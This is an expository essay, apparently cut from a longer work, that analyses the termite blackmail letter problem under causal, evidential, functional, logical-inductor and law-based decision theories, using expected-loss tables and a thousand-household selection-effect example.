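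Yudkowsky and Soares describe *p* as the agent's prior probability of termites, but their formula also conditions on the letter. This can change the probability a great deal, depending on how likely she thought she was to pay. With a perfect predictor and a 10% prior, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Her earlier estimate that she would pay | Termites, given the letter | U(pay) | U(refuse) |
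|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | −$13,195 | −$12,195 |
| 50% | 10% | −$101,000 | −$100,000 |
| 10% | 50% | −$501,000 | −$500,000 |
| 1% | 91.7% | −$917,667 | −$916,667 |
| 0% | 100% | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |

An agent who knows that she follows CDT belongs in the bottom row. She knows she will refuse, so she can infer from the letter that she has termites. An agent who is less sure she will refuse moves down the table as she notices herself leaning that way, and she becomes steadily more confident that she has termites. Her choice is the same in every row because the gap between the last two columns is always $1,000.

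### The predictor who would have erred

Suppose she refuses, and an exterminator then finds the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent has to give an odd answer when asked what would have happened if she had paid. She holds fixed everything upstream of her act, so she says the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have lost another $1,000. But the predictor never sends a letter to someone who has termites and will pay, so she has described a world in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a hint of why CDT fails in other problems.

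The letter came, the house has termites, and the predictor is always right. If she had paid, these three things could not all have been true, so any answer to the question has to give up at least one of them.

| What she gives up | What she imagines if she had paid | Imagined loss |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's accuracy | Termites, a letter and a wasted payment | $1,001,000 |
| The letter | Termites, and no letter to respond to | $1,000,000 |
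| The termites | A sound house, a letter and a payment | $1,000 |

Her actual loss is $1,000,000, so paying looks worthwhile only if she drops the assumption that she has termites when she imagines paying. Standard CDT drops the assumption that the predictor is accurate. FDT, which intervenes on the decision function instead of the act, drops the assumption that she received the letter.

A causalist can reply that imagining an error is different from expecting one. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They compare the scenarios an agent constructs while making a decision to notes on scratch paper, which are based on her beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. They also accept that a causal agent facing a perfect predictor has accurate beliefs about it, but they object that she consults the wrong scenario.

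Ordinary counterfactuals break regularities too. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara explains that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if the laws of nature are deterministic, then had anything in the present been different, including someone's choice, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Yet someone who believes in determinism can say "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" without doubting physics. On this view, the predictor's imagined mistake is another case of the same oddity. Supporters of FDT also can't easily object to strange suppositions, since their own theory asks an agent to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give.

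The causal way of imagining things seems right in a case from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*. An agent can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle with an excellent record tells her that she will take the $1. She should still take the $100. If she takes the $1 and protests that it was inevitable, Gallow answers that being known is different from being inevitable. If she had taken the $100, the oracle would have either said something else or been wrong.

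This reply shows that the causal agent's scenario is coherent and that she can use it without deceiving herself. It does not show that the scenario is the best one to choose by, and McNamara reports that several authors have used the same feature of counterfactuals to construct counterexamples to CDT. The objection has little force for the letter, because she still has termites whether she gives up the predictor's accuracy or the letter, and she has no reason to wish she had paid. The imagined error matters more in problems where it makes a bad act look good.

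### A causal agent that learns by experiment

Standard CDT takes the causal graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to Pearl for how an agent might infer one from observation and experiment. An agent that tries to infer the graph when facing the letter-writer can end up paying.

Researchers in and around MIRI have studied agents of this kind, built on *logical inductors*. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or computed, including statements about what the agent running it will do, and improves these probabilities the longer it runs. The agent faces the same problem repeatedly. On a small share of occasions, which it cannot predict, it *explores*, meaning that it takes an act whether or not that act looks best. Exploration gives the agent experience of every act and keeps the probability of each above zero, so it avoids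 the undefined expressions that arose for the evidential agent.

The evidential version, LIEDT, rates an act by the average result when it takes that act for any reason. The causal version, LICDT, counts only the cases where it takes the act while exploring. Exploration plays the same role as the coin toss in a randomised medical trial. If doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, the patients who get it were not healthier to begin with, so any later difference must be due to the drug.

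Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster each time, and an AI researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding half the cost of the disaster. The letter follows the same rule as the homeowner's, with the disaster in place of termites. The researcher foresees exploratory acts as well as deliberate ones. So whenever LICDT has received a letter and explored by paying, there was no disaster, and it lost only the payment. Whenever it explored by refusing, there was a disaster, and it lost twice as much. LICDT learns both averages accurately, makes the same comparison as the evidential agent, and comes to pay whenever it isn't exploring.

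The trial goes wrong because the researcher knows how the coin will land and chooses whom to write to accordingly. Disasters strike 1% of the time whether the agent is going to pay or refuse, but LICDT considers only the cases in which a letter came, which the researcher has already filtered.

If the researcher knows no more than the agent does about when it will explore, he can only base his prediction on its usual behaviour, and LICDT refuses to pay. If LICDT usually pays, a letter means there is no disaster, and when it explores by refusing, it finds that it has kept its money and suffered no harm. If it usually refuses, a letter means there is a disaster, and exploring by paying only adds to the loss. Like LICDT, LIEDT pays a researcher who can foresee exploration and refuses one who can't. In Newcomb's problem, both agents take one box if the predictor foresees everything and two boxes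 if it knows no more than they do.

A conjectured principle called the *law of logical causality* underlies this pattern. It holds that an agent must treat an event as causally downstream of her act if learning about the event would change the probability she gives to that act. The idea is that an agent who knows the state of her own deliberation already has all the evidence her past could give her about what she will do. If learning of an event still gives her new evidence about her act, the event must reflect the act more closely than she can foresee it, as an effect would.

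The law implies that a homeowner who has the letter should treat the termites as an effect of her refusal. If she learned that the house was infested, she would conclude that she was going to refuse, and if she learned that it was sound, she would conclude that she was going to pay. Because the state of the house is evidence about her act, the law counts it as an effect of that act, and she pays in order to control it. A standard causalist will object that the termites were there before the letter, and that a law which reverses the order has misidentified the causes. That is a fair objection to LICDT as a version of CDT. But it also means that the causal agent's refusal depends on already knowing how termites get into houses, and that she could reach the wrong answer if she had to learn what her acts affect by experimenting on people who had received letters.

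LICDT can also refuse, for a bad reason, when disasters are much rarer than exploration. Suppose it explores by the rule "if you are more than 99% sure what you will do, do something else", and the disaster strikes one time in a million. If the agent paid on at least 1% of all occasions, a million occasions would include at least 10,000 letters followed by payment and about one letter caused by a disaster. On seeing a letter, the agent would be about 99.99% sure that it would pay. The rule would then make it refuse, and the researcher, foreseeing this, would write only when a disaster had struck. So the agent must pay on fewer than 1% of occasions. On most occasions, the researcher checks what the agent would do, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing.

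The agent keeps its money only because it repeatedly comes close to being too confident that it will pay, not because it has learned that paying is useless. The argument also requires disasters to be much rarer than exploration, so it would not help a homeowner with a 10% chance of termites unless she acted against her own judgement far more than 10% of the time.

### If the sender can see the future

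The sender in the original story uses facts about the homeowner to predict what she will do. Suppose instead that he looks into a crystal ball, so that her payment next week helps cause the letter today. The graph then has an arrow from the act to the letter. Gallow reserves the word *foreknowledge* for cases like this, in which future events cause someone's knowledge of them.

One of Gallow's examples has almost the same structure as the letter. There are two gifts under the Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a purely decorative sticker to put on one of them. An oracle from the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put it on your own?

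Standard CDT gives no reason to pay, since the sticker does not move the toy. Gallow imagines a version of the case in which your sister decides whether to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and you have seen inside both gifts. Whichever gift has the toy, you would think she was wasting her money if she paid. Gallow argues that the temptation to pay comes from confusing control over what you can reasonably believe with control over the world. An exterminator who had already inspected the homeowner's house would likewise think she was wasting her $1,000.

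Christopher Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* proposes a different rule, building on earlier work that uses causal graphs to interpret CDT. As Gallow presents the two theories, a standard causal agent first updates on her evidence and then asks what each act would bring about, while Hitchcock's agent imagines the intervention first and updates afterwards. Gallow proves that the order makes no difference unless the evidence concerns something downstream of the act, as the oracle's message does in the sticker case. If you imagine putting the sticker on your own gift and then update on the message, you will be certain that you have the toy, whereas if you imagine putting it on your sister's, you will be certain that you have the coal. Hitchcock's rule therefore requires you to put the sticker on your own gift.

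Neither philosopher discusses the termite letter in these papers, but their rules have clear consequences for it. When the letter rests on a prediction, it is causally upstream of the act, so Hitchcock's agent refuses to pay, as standard CDT does. When the letter comes from a crystal ball, she pays. She imagines paying, which leaves the chance of termites at 10%, and then takes the letter into account. If she pays, it comes only to houses without termites, so she loses $1,000. If she imagines refusing, it comes only to infested houses, so she loses $1,000,000. Gallow's agent refuses in both cases, because the termites are independent of her act.

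Gallow also describes a rule due to Reuben Stern, under which the agent imagines intervening on the foreknown event as well as on her act. If that event is the arrival of the letter, intervening on it cuts its link to the termites, so their probability stays at the prior 10%. She expects to lose $101,000 by paying and $100,000 by refusing, so she refuses. A causal agent can therefore take foreknowledge into account without paying for good news, though Stern's rule does this by ignoring the letter's evidence about her house.

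### If the predictor's accuracy is a law

Some philosophers have changed CDT so that an agent ignores outcomes that would require a law of nature to fail. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe Simone, who is sure that the universe is deterministic. She can bet on a statement about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the statement is true, the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. Using her 99% estimate, standard CDT values the bet at $9,899.90, even though she will lose $10 if she bets and the laws hold.

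Their remedy is Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first rules out any combination of act and state that she should not take seriously, such as one she is certain would break a law. For each act, she then recalculates her probabilities over the remaining states and works out causal expected utility in the usual way. Simone rules out winning the car, finds that betting is worth −$10, and declines.

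Sandgren and Williamson do not mention the letter, but it is easy to apply their steps to it. Suppose the homeowner is certain that her sender's accuracy follows from the laws of nature, perhaps because he calculates what she will do from a complete description of the past. With the letter in hand, she strikes out paying with termites and refusing without them, since either would require the sender to be wrong. That leaves one state for each act:

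U(pay) = 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000

U(refuse) = 1 × (−$1,000,000) = −$1,000,000

So she pays. Like EDT, the theory holds the letter and the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the presence of termites vary with her act. Sandgren and Williamson deny that their agent is managing the news, because she rules outcomes out for being unlawful, not for being unlikely given her act. But her reason for paying can't be that it helps, and it is hard to see what she gains apart from good news.

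Her answer depends on why the sender is infallible. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent should also exclude outcomes that an oracle or a god has ruled out. If she shouldn't, she pays nothing to an infallible sender whose accuracy doesn't follow from any law. They also leave open whether she must be certain, be highly confident, or know that an outcome would break a law before she excludes it. None of these standards makes her pay a sender who merely has a 99% record, since confidence in a person's accuracy is different from confidence that a mistake would break a law.

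The same steps lead an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the laws guarantee that the predictor is right. When she considers taking both boxes, she rules out the possibility that the opaque box is full, and when she considers taking only that box, she rules out the possibility that it is empty. She is then comparing $1,000 with $1,000,000. Many causalists will find this result unwelcome. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that causal decision theory can recommend two boxes in every version of the problem, as its inventors hoped it would.

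In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard method of assessing counterfactuals, which implies that deterministic laws would have failed if anyone had acted otherwise. If the laws would still have held, something in the past must have been different. For the homeowner, that could be the letter or the termites, and holding the laws fixed does not settle which. She has a reason to pay only if it is the termites.

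*Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) proposes that an agent should follow EDT if she thinks that facts her act doesn't affect determine what she will do, and CDT otherwise. This seems to imply that the homeowner should pay if she thinks the letter, the state of her house and the laws of nature together determine her choice, and refuse if she thinks they leave it open.

Theories that make an exception for certainty also face an old objection from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who argued that a tiny drop in the predictor's reliability should not change what an agent ought to do. On the strict reading of Selective CDT, a homeowner who is certain that the sender could not lawfully be wrong pays him, while one who is 99.9999% certain refuses. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the small drop can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one. Standard CDT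 has no such jump, but it values Simone's bet at almost the full price of the car. Some causalists, whom Sandgren and Williamson call die-hards, accept that valuation and say she should bet. They can refuse the letter whoever sends it.

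## Working out the functional answer

Followers of FDT and standard CDT both refuse to pay, but they do different calculations. The FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" on receiving the letter. She would then get the letter when her house had no termites instead of when it did, and she would lose $1,000 each time, but termites would be just as common.

### The formula

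Yudkowsky and Soares get their formula by changing the causal one in two places. In the notation used so far, it is

U(output) = Σ P(state | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = output)) × U(output, state)

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for her graph of what depends on what, and *x* for what she has observed. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in her model that represents what her decision function returns given those inputs. She sets it to "pay", follows the arrows in *G* to see what else changes, and works out her expected utility. Then she does the same for "refuse" and chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

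This looks circular because the model contains a variable whose name refers to the model. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can reason about the variable without knowing its value in advance, and that a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

The first change from CDT is that a functional agent sets the logical fact of what her decision function returns for a given input, rather than the physical fact of what her body does.

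The second change is in how the agent responds to an observation. The causal formula conditions on the letter, so the agent discards every possibility in which no letter came. In the functional formula, the letter is only an input to the function. A homeowner who has read the letter sets FDT(*P*, *G*, letter), one who has received nothing sets FDT(*P*, *G*, no letter), and neither discards any possibilities.

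That usually makes no difference to what the agent does, though it can sound like ignoring evidence. Suppose 40% of mornings are cloudy, and it rains on half of the cloudy days and never on clear ones. Carrying an umbrella lowers a commuter's utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 10. A causal agent who sees clouds compares a loss of 1 with an expected loss of 5. A functional agent who sees clouds asks what her function should return on cloudy mornings. "Carry it" means a loss of 1 on 40% of mornings, or 0.4 on average, and "leave it" means an expected loss of 5 on 40% of mornings, or 2 on average. What she does on clear mornings is a separate variable, which she holds fixed. Both agents take the umbrella when it is cloudy and leave it at home when it isn't.

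The functional agent's figures are the causal agent's multiplied by 0.4, the chance of clouds. That factor is the same for both outputs because the chance of clouds does not depend on how she would respond to them. In the blackmail case, the sender considers how the homeowner would respond, so the chance of a letter differs between the outputs and she has to include it in her calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, covering every possible observation. The difference doesn't matter here, since a homeowner who gets no letter has nobody to pay.

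### What depends on the output

The formula is reliable only if the graph is accurate, so the agent needs to know which things depend on the output of her function. Yudkowsky and Soares call two physical systems *subjunctively dependent* on a function when both compute it. Their example is two distant calculators that both show 7336 because they compute the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agreement doesn't require a common cause, such as the history shared by all calculators on Earth. They imagine one of the two calculators on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The two would still agree, although their builders never had any contact.

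Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

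The relation can also hold imperfectly. Someone who sees 7336 on one calculator can be fairly sure of what the other shows, though a circuit fault might have changed a digit. Similarly, the predictions of someone who sometimes misjudges people still depend, though less tightly, on what those people's decision functions return.

The sender of the letter has worked out what the homeowner would do, so the prediction depends on the output of her decision function, but whether she has termites does not. Among people who have received the letter, refusing is correlated with having termites. A functional agent treats this like the matching colours of the calculators, as a correlation that doesn't depend on her function's output. She therefore doesn't expect that the termites would be gone if her function had returned something else.

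Newcomb's problem contains only the first kind of correlation and the smoking lesion problem only the second. The letter contains both, so it is a good test of whether a theory distinguishes them. An evidential agent relies on both correlations when she weighs her options, a causal agent relies on neither, and a functional agent relies only on the first, which is between her output and the prediction.

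### The graph for the letter

In the functional agent's graph, the predictor's decision depends on the infestation and on what her function outputs when she receives the letter. Whether the predictor sends the letter determines whether she carries out that output or her output for "no letter". Her act and the infestation together determine her loss. Nothing she controls affects the infestation.

The causal agent's graph looks much the same as the functional agent's, with a "predisposition" in place of the decision function. But the causal agent sets the act, which comes after the letter, while the functional agent sets her decision function's output, which comes before the letter and affects the prediction. If she sets her output for "letter" to "pay", the predictor foresees payment and writes only if the house is sound, so the chance of a letter is 90%. If she sets it to "refuse", the predictor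 writes only if the house is infested, so the chance of a letter is 10%. The chance of termites is 10% in both cases.

Drawing this graph takes judgement, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which things depend on a function's output. Such a method would rest on a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles, which nobody has yet. In the letter problem, though, the description specifies these dependencies.

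### Four worlds, two at a time

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares explains the same structure without a graph. He labels four worlds by whether there is a letter (L) or not (N) and whether there are termites (T) or not (N): LT, NT, LN and NN. An accurate predictor makes two of the four impossible, and the homeowner's output determines which two.

If the homeowner's function returns "refuse", the possible worlds are LT and NN. If it returns "pay", they are LN and NT. Each pair contains one world with termites and one without, so a 10% chance of termites is consistent with either pair. The homeowner chooses between the pairs but does not influence which world in the chosen pair is real.

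This answers a worry from Soares's correspondent, who suspected that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. The correspondent wanted to start from a stated probability of termites and see whether a person could change her strategy without that probability having to change. She can, because only the letter's arrival has to change. Soares says the real question is whether she would pay $1,000 to make sure the letter comes only when she has no termites.

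### What each output costs

With a perfect predictor and the usual figures, the expected losses are as follows.

| Output on receiving the letter | Loss when a letter comes | Loss when none comes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | 0.9 × $0 = $0 | $100,000 |

Refusing is $900 better on average. The expected termite loss is $100,000 either way, but someone who would pay also has a 90% chance of getting a letter and paying $1,000.

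The table also shows where the evidential agent's reasoning differs from the functional agent's. An evidential agent who has read the letter uses only the column for cases in which a letter comes, and she divides each entry by the chance of a letter. That gives her losses of $1,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing. She leaves out the million dollars that payers lose to termites, because that loss is in the column for cases in which no letter comes.

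In the lecture notes *XOR Blackmail*, Melas Kyriazi (2023) does both calculations on one model, in which termites cost 100 and the sender demands 10. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying costs 19 on average and refusing costs 10. Conditional on receiving the letter, paying costs 10 in the notes, and the same steps give 100 for refusing. The first calculation uses only ordinary conditional probabilities, so updateless versions of EDT can also reach the functional answer.

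Errors by the predictor barely affect the result. At 99% accuracy, 1% of the payers with sound houses escape the letter, which lowers the expected cost of paying by $9. But 1% of the payers with infested houses get a letter by mistake and lose another $1,000 on top of the damage, which raises it by $1. Paying therefore costs $100,892. In general the cost is

$100,000 + $1,000 × [*t*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *t*)*q*]

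where *t* is the prior, here 10%, and *q* the predictor's accuracy. The expression in brackets is the chance that a payer gets a letter. Paying costs $100,820 if the predictor is right 90% of the time and $100,500 if the predictor is guessing, while refusing always costs $100,000. A functional agent therefore has no threshold of accuracy like the 50.14% at which the evidential agent starts to pay. The amount of damage doesn't matter to her either. If termites cost a billion dollars, both totals would rise equally, and with a perfect predictor the gap would still be $900.

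The $100,000 expected loss is based on the prior, which she uses only to compare outputs. Once she has the letter, if she knows that she refuses and that the predictor never errs, the letter means she has termites, and she expects to lose the full million. *termite dilemma* points out that a letter to someone who predictably refuses amounts to a free warning, which is useful if it lets the recipient call an exterminator sooner. The figures above leave out that benefit.

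### An extra $1,000 in a draft

A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a different total for paying. In that draft, paying loses $1,001,000 if there are termites and $1,000 if there are none, so the expected loss is $101,000 with a 10% prior probability of termites. The expected loss from refusing is still $100,000.

The draft counts the $1,000 payment in every case, even when a payer has termites. But a perfect predictor sends her no letter in that case, so she has nothing to pay. In the exchange with his correspondent, Soares counts the payment only when the letter comes, as the table above does.

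The correction changes the argument slightly but not the verdict. Both the draft and the 2017 version of the paper argue that refusing dominates because it is $1,000 better with or without termites. That comparison is right for a causal agent, who treats the letter as fixed when she imagines paying. A functional agent facing a perfect predictor should count the two outputs as tied if there are termites, since she loses $1,000,000 either way, and refusing as better only if there are none. Refusing is still never worse and sometimes better, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares require for one output to dominate another.

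The functional agent would still refuse if the letter did not depend on her output. Suppose the sender predicts from an old questionnaire, whose answers her current output could not have affected. If the questionnaire marked her as someone who refuses, the letter comes only with termites. Paying then adds $1,000 to the damage in 10% of cases, for an expected loss of $100,100. If it marked her as someone who pays, the letter comes only without termites, and paying brings the expected loss to $100,900. Refusing keeps it at $100,000 either way. She can therefore refuse without knowing how the sender makes predictions. In Newcomb's problem she would need to know, because there she takes one box only if the prediction depends on her output.

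### With the letter in her hand

All of these sums give weight to cases in which no letter comes, but the homeowner is holding one. The sender is honest and never errs, so "if I pay, I have no termites" follows from what she knows. Soares's correspondent concluded that the best strategy is never to pay at the outset, but to pay once the letter has arrived. Someone can accept every number in the table and still hold this view, because the homeowner can see that the column for people without letters doesn't apply to her. In the other column, refusing looks a thousand times worse than paying.

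Soares is too quick to call the homeowner's sentence "if I pay I will have no termites" false on the grounds that paying can't affect whether she has them. On one reading, the sentence is true. Recall the lamp that lights only when exactly one of two switches is up. While it is lit, "if the left switch is up, the right one is down" is true. But if the left switch is down and someone pushes it up, the right switch won't move and the lamp will go out. The homeowner's sentence is true in the same way. Soares can fairly deny only that paying would affect the termites as pushing a switch would affect the lamp.

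The comparison helps Soares only up to a point. A lamp can go out after someone moves a switch, but the letter is already on the table and will stay there whatever the agent does. If the functional agent imagines that paying would have meant no letter, she needs a reason to care about a possibility she can see is false.

Soares's reason is that, to decide whether to write to someone whose house has no termites, the predictor has to consider a situation in which she is reading the letter and work out what she would do. If she would refuse to pay, that situation contradicts the rule for sending letters, so the predictor can't bring it about and sends nothing. Soares suggests that the recipient assume she doesn't yet know whether her own situation is consistent. She may be in a scenario that the predictor is only considering, and refusing would make that scenario inconsistent and so prevent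 it from happening.

Soares accepts that refusing doesn't make a real letter vanish. "Forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked," he writes, and he thinks that is enough. Levinstein compares the reasoning to *backward induction* in game theory, in which a player works back from the end of a game and has to consider positions that rational players would never reach. What she would do in those positions still matters because it affects how the others play earlier.

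### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares thinks all decisions work this way. In a deterministic world, an agent will perform only one of the acts she considers, so a complete description of the world would contradict her performing any of the others. A programmer writes tax software so that any output except a correct return would contradict how the machine runs. Likewise, an agent who picks the best option makes it contradictory for her to do anything worse. The title of the exchange, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, comes from this idea.

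The slogan about making bad outcomes inconsistent doesn't settle what to do about the letter, because it also seems to support the evidential agent's decision to pay. Her paying makes LT, the world with a letter and termites, inconsistent, and no world is much worse than LT.

Paying rules out LT but makes NT possible, in which she has termites and receives no letter, and NT has the same 10% chance. Paying also replaces NN, in which she loses nothing, with LN, in which she loses $1,000. Whichever output she picks, one termite world is possible and the other is not, so the million-dollar loss is equally likely. The only loss she can avoid is the $1,000. This conclusion depends on comparing whole pairs of worlds, with their probabilities, which is the policy comparison from the table.

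### Does she need to think she might be imaginary?

Some supporters of FDT take literally Soares's picture of a reader who may be inside the predictor's deliberations. They say an agent can't tell whether she is the real person or a simulation the predictor is running. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects this reply in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent knows she isn't it. If she were the simulation and cared only about herself, she would have no reason to care what happened to the person outside.

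Commenters on the essay answered both points. First, if an agent can notice something that distinguishes her from the simulation, she may act differently because of it, which would make the simulation a poor guide to her behaviour. Second, someone inside a simulation might well want the real person to do well. The first answer is sound but limited, because a predictor can be accurate without producing anything that has experiences, just as a person can often tell what a friend would do without creating a copy of the friend.

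Suppose the homeowner does take the picture literally. The predictor imagines her reading the letter once, whether or not her house is infested, and imagined readings feel just like real ones. Suppose too that she cares only about the real homeowner's money, and that 10 of every 100 houses are infested. If she would pay, then for every 100 houses there are 100 imagined readings, 10 of which concern infested houses, and 90 real letters, all to sound houses. So 10 of the 190 readings, or 5.3%, concern an infested house. If she would refuse, there are the same 100 imagined readings but only 10 real letters, all to infested houses, so the share is 20 of 110, or 18.2%.

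If she counts in this way and follows EDT, she still pays, because her expected loss is about $53,600 if she pays and about $181,800 if she refuses. The possibility that she is imaginary makes refusing look less bad, but not nearly enough to change her decision.

She would refuse if she accepted the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the view about self-locating belief discussed in the case of John and his kidnappers. On that view, she learns only that somebody in her position, real or imagined, reads the letter at least once. That happens at every house, so it gives her no evidence about termites, and her expected loss is $100,900 if she pays and $100,000 if she refuses. But Isaacs and Levinstein reckon that most specialists reject the thesis, and it would be odd to base the case for refusing on it.

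A follower of FDT doesn't need this picture. She compares outputs across all four worlds, wherever she thinks she is, so she gets the same two totals without assuming anything about imaginary readers. Soares himself introduces the picture as one way to think about the reasoning, and it may help a reader see why the no-letter worlds matter.

The policy comparison alone can't persuade someone who agrees that refusing is the better policy but still wants to know why she should follow it now. By the end of the exchange, the correspondent holds this position. He accepts that FDT is best in advance but thinks that a person who cares about her own life from here on should act on what she has learned. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that a theory of rational choice concerns what it makes sense to do at the time of acting, and that a disposition can be good to have without being rational to act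 on.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to that essay, treats the dispute as an old one from game theory. A predictor who asks what someone would do in a situation that may never arise is in effect another player, responding to that person's strategy. Players often do well by adopting a strategy that leaves them worse off on the rare occasions when the other side calls their bluff. According to the reply, critics judge the choice made in a single branch while defenders judge the whole policy, and the word "rational" probably can't decide between them.

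With the letter, though, a refuser doesn't have to give anything up for the sake of the policy. In the bad branch, where the letter has come and the house is infested, the termites have already cost her the million, and paying would not get any of it back. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the principle that an agent who knows how the world is shouldn't choose an act that simply leaves her worse off, and by that principle, too, she should keep the $1,000. The correspondent said earlier that paying was best once the letter had come, but ends by recommending that people act on their information "as per CDT", which here means refusing. Someone still has a reason to pay only if they judge the branch as an evidentialist does, by how people who have received the letter tend to fare.

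## Comparing the answers by what they cost

People who get the letter and pay lose far less than people who get it and refuse. But people who *would* pay if they got it lose slightly more, on average, than people who would refuse. These comparisons seem to support opposite choices because only the second includes people who never get the letter.

### A thousand households

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, 100 of them with termites, and a predictor who is never wrong runs the scheme on every household. The table compares what happens if everyone would pay with what happens if everyone would refuse.

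| | All would pay | All would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 900, all to sound houses | 100, all to infested houses |
| Money the sender collects | $900,000 | $0 |
| Total losses | $100.9 million | $100 million |
| Average loss, households with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss, households without one | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The town loses $900,000 more if its people are payers, and all of that goes to the sender. Yet a journalist who interviewed only the households with letters would conclude that being a payer saves a lot of money, while interviewing only the households without letters would lead her to the opposite conclusion.

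This is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by how their members were chosen. None of the 900 households that get letters in the first column are among the 100 that get them in the second.

If the whole town switches from refusing to paying, the 100 infested households stop getting letters but still lose $1,000,000 each. The 900 sound households start getting letters and lose $1,000 each. The average loss among households that get letters falls from $1,000,000 to $1,000, although no household is better off and 900 are worse off.

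### Which count should guide someone with a letter

A homeowner who has the letter can reasonably object to being compared with the whole town. Other people with letters seem to be the natural comparison, and for forecasting they are. Her bank would be right to expect her to lose $1,000 if it knew she would pay, and $1 million if it knew she would refuse.

To choose well, she needs to compare paying with refusing while keeping the condition of her house the same. The average outcomes for people who get the letter don't give her this comparison, because the payers have sound houses and the refusers have termites. She can make the comparison by holding fixed either the letter, as a causal agent does, or the sender's rule, as a functional agent does. Paying is never better either way, so she doesn't need to know whether her house has termites.

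An evidentialist will answer that she can't hold the condition of her house fixed when she reasons, because her choice is evidence about whether it is infested. But she agrees that paying has never turned an infested house into a sound one. She can still claim that she should choose whichever act comes with the better forecast, but the town's switch to paying improved the forecast for people with letters and left nobody better off. The count over all the households is the better guide because the number of infested houses is the same whether the town pays or refuses.

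### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem argue that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare, and that one-boxers tend to end up richer. This is usually called the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. As Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, anyone can foresee this result, so a theory that recommends taking both boxes recommends the option with the foreseeably worse return.

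Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. They defend it against the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who described a case in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. They object, among other things, that the case is subtly incoherent.

Whether the letter is another case of that kind depends on which people we compare. Evidential agents end up richer than refusers among people who receive the letter, but poorer on average across the whole town.

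Newcomb's problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because everyone in the comparison gets to play. It would if an infallible predictor invited every two-boxer but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among the players, one-boxers would win $1,000,000 each and two-boxers $1,000. But a rich one-boxer who asked the two-boxers why they weren't rich would be ignoring the 9,999 one-boxers who weren't invited for each one who was. Counting everyone, one-boxers would win an average of $100 and two-boxers $1,000.

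The ambiguity is also a problem for the case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to settle disputes by dominance, because theories differ in how they define hypothetical alternatives and therefore in which acts count as dominant. They prefer to measure "utility achieved", the average utility an agent would get if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. But their statement of the dilemma ends by assuming that the letter has arrived. If facing it repeatedly means getting letter after letter, payers achieve more. Refusers achieve more only if the dilemma begins earlier, when the sender starts investigating the house. The earlier starting point is reasonable because it includes everyone the scheme affects, but it needs an argument, so "utility achieved" is not as neutral a measure as it appears.

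### Does the problem reward a bad theory?

According to Schwarz, two-boxers have a standard reply to the argument from results. They grant that one-boxers tend to do better but deny that this is because one-boxers choose better. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about a causal agent named Causey who keeps choosing to take shocks, includes a version of this reply. In it, a causal theorist can say that all the outcomes typically available to agents like Causey involve a shock, so choosing an ordinary shock over a worse one is no embarrassment.

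The reply works well for the letter. A refuser who gets the letter has an infested house, so she could lose $1,000,000 by refusing or $1,001,000 by paying, and she chose the smaller loss. A payer who gets it has a sound house and chose to lose $1,000 when she could have lost nothing. She ends up richer than the refuser because her house is sound. *Newcomb University* notes that opponents may define "available" differently. An evidentialist could count only outcomes in which the predictor is right, which leaves −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, but this again compares a sound house with an infested one.

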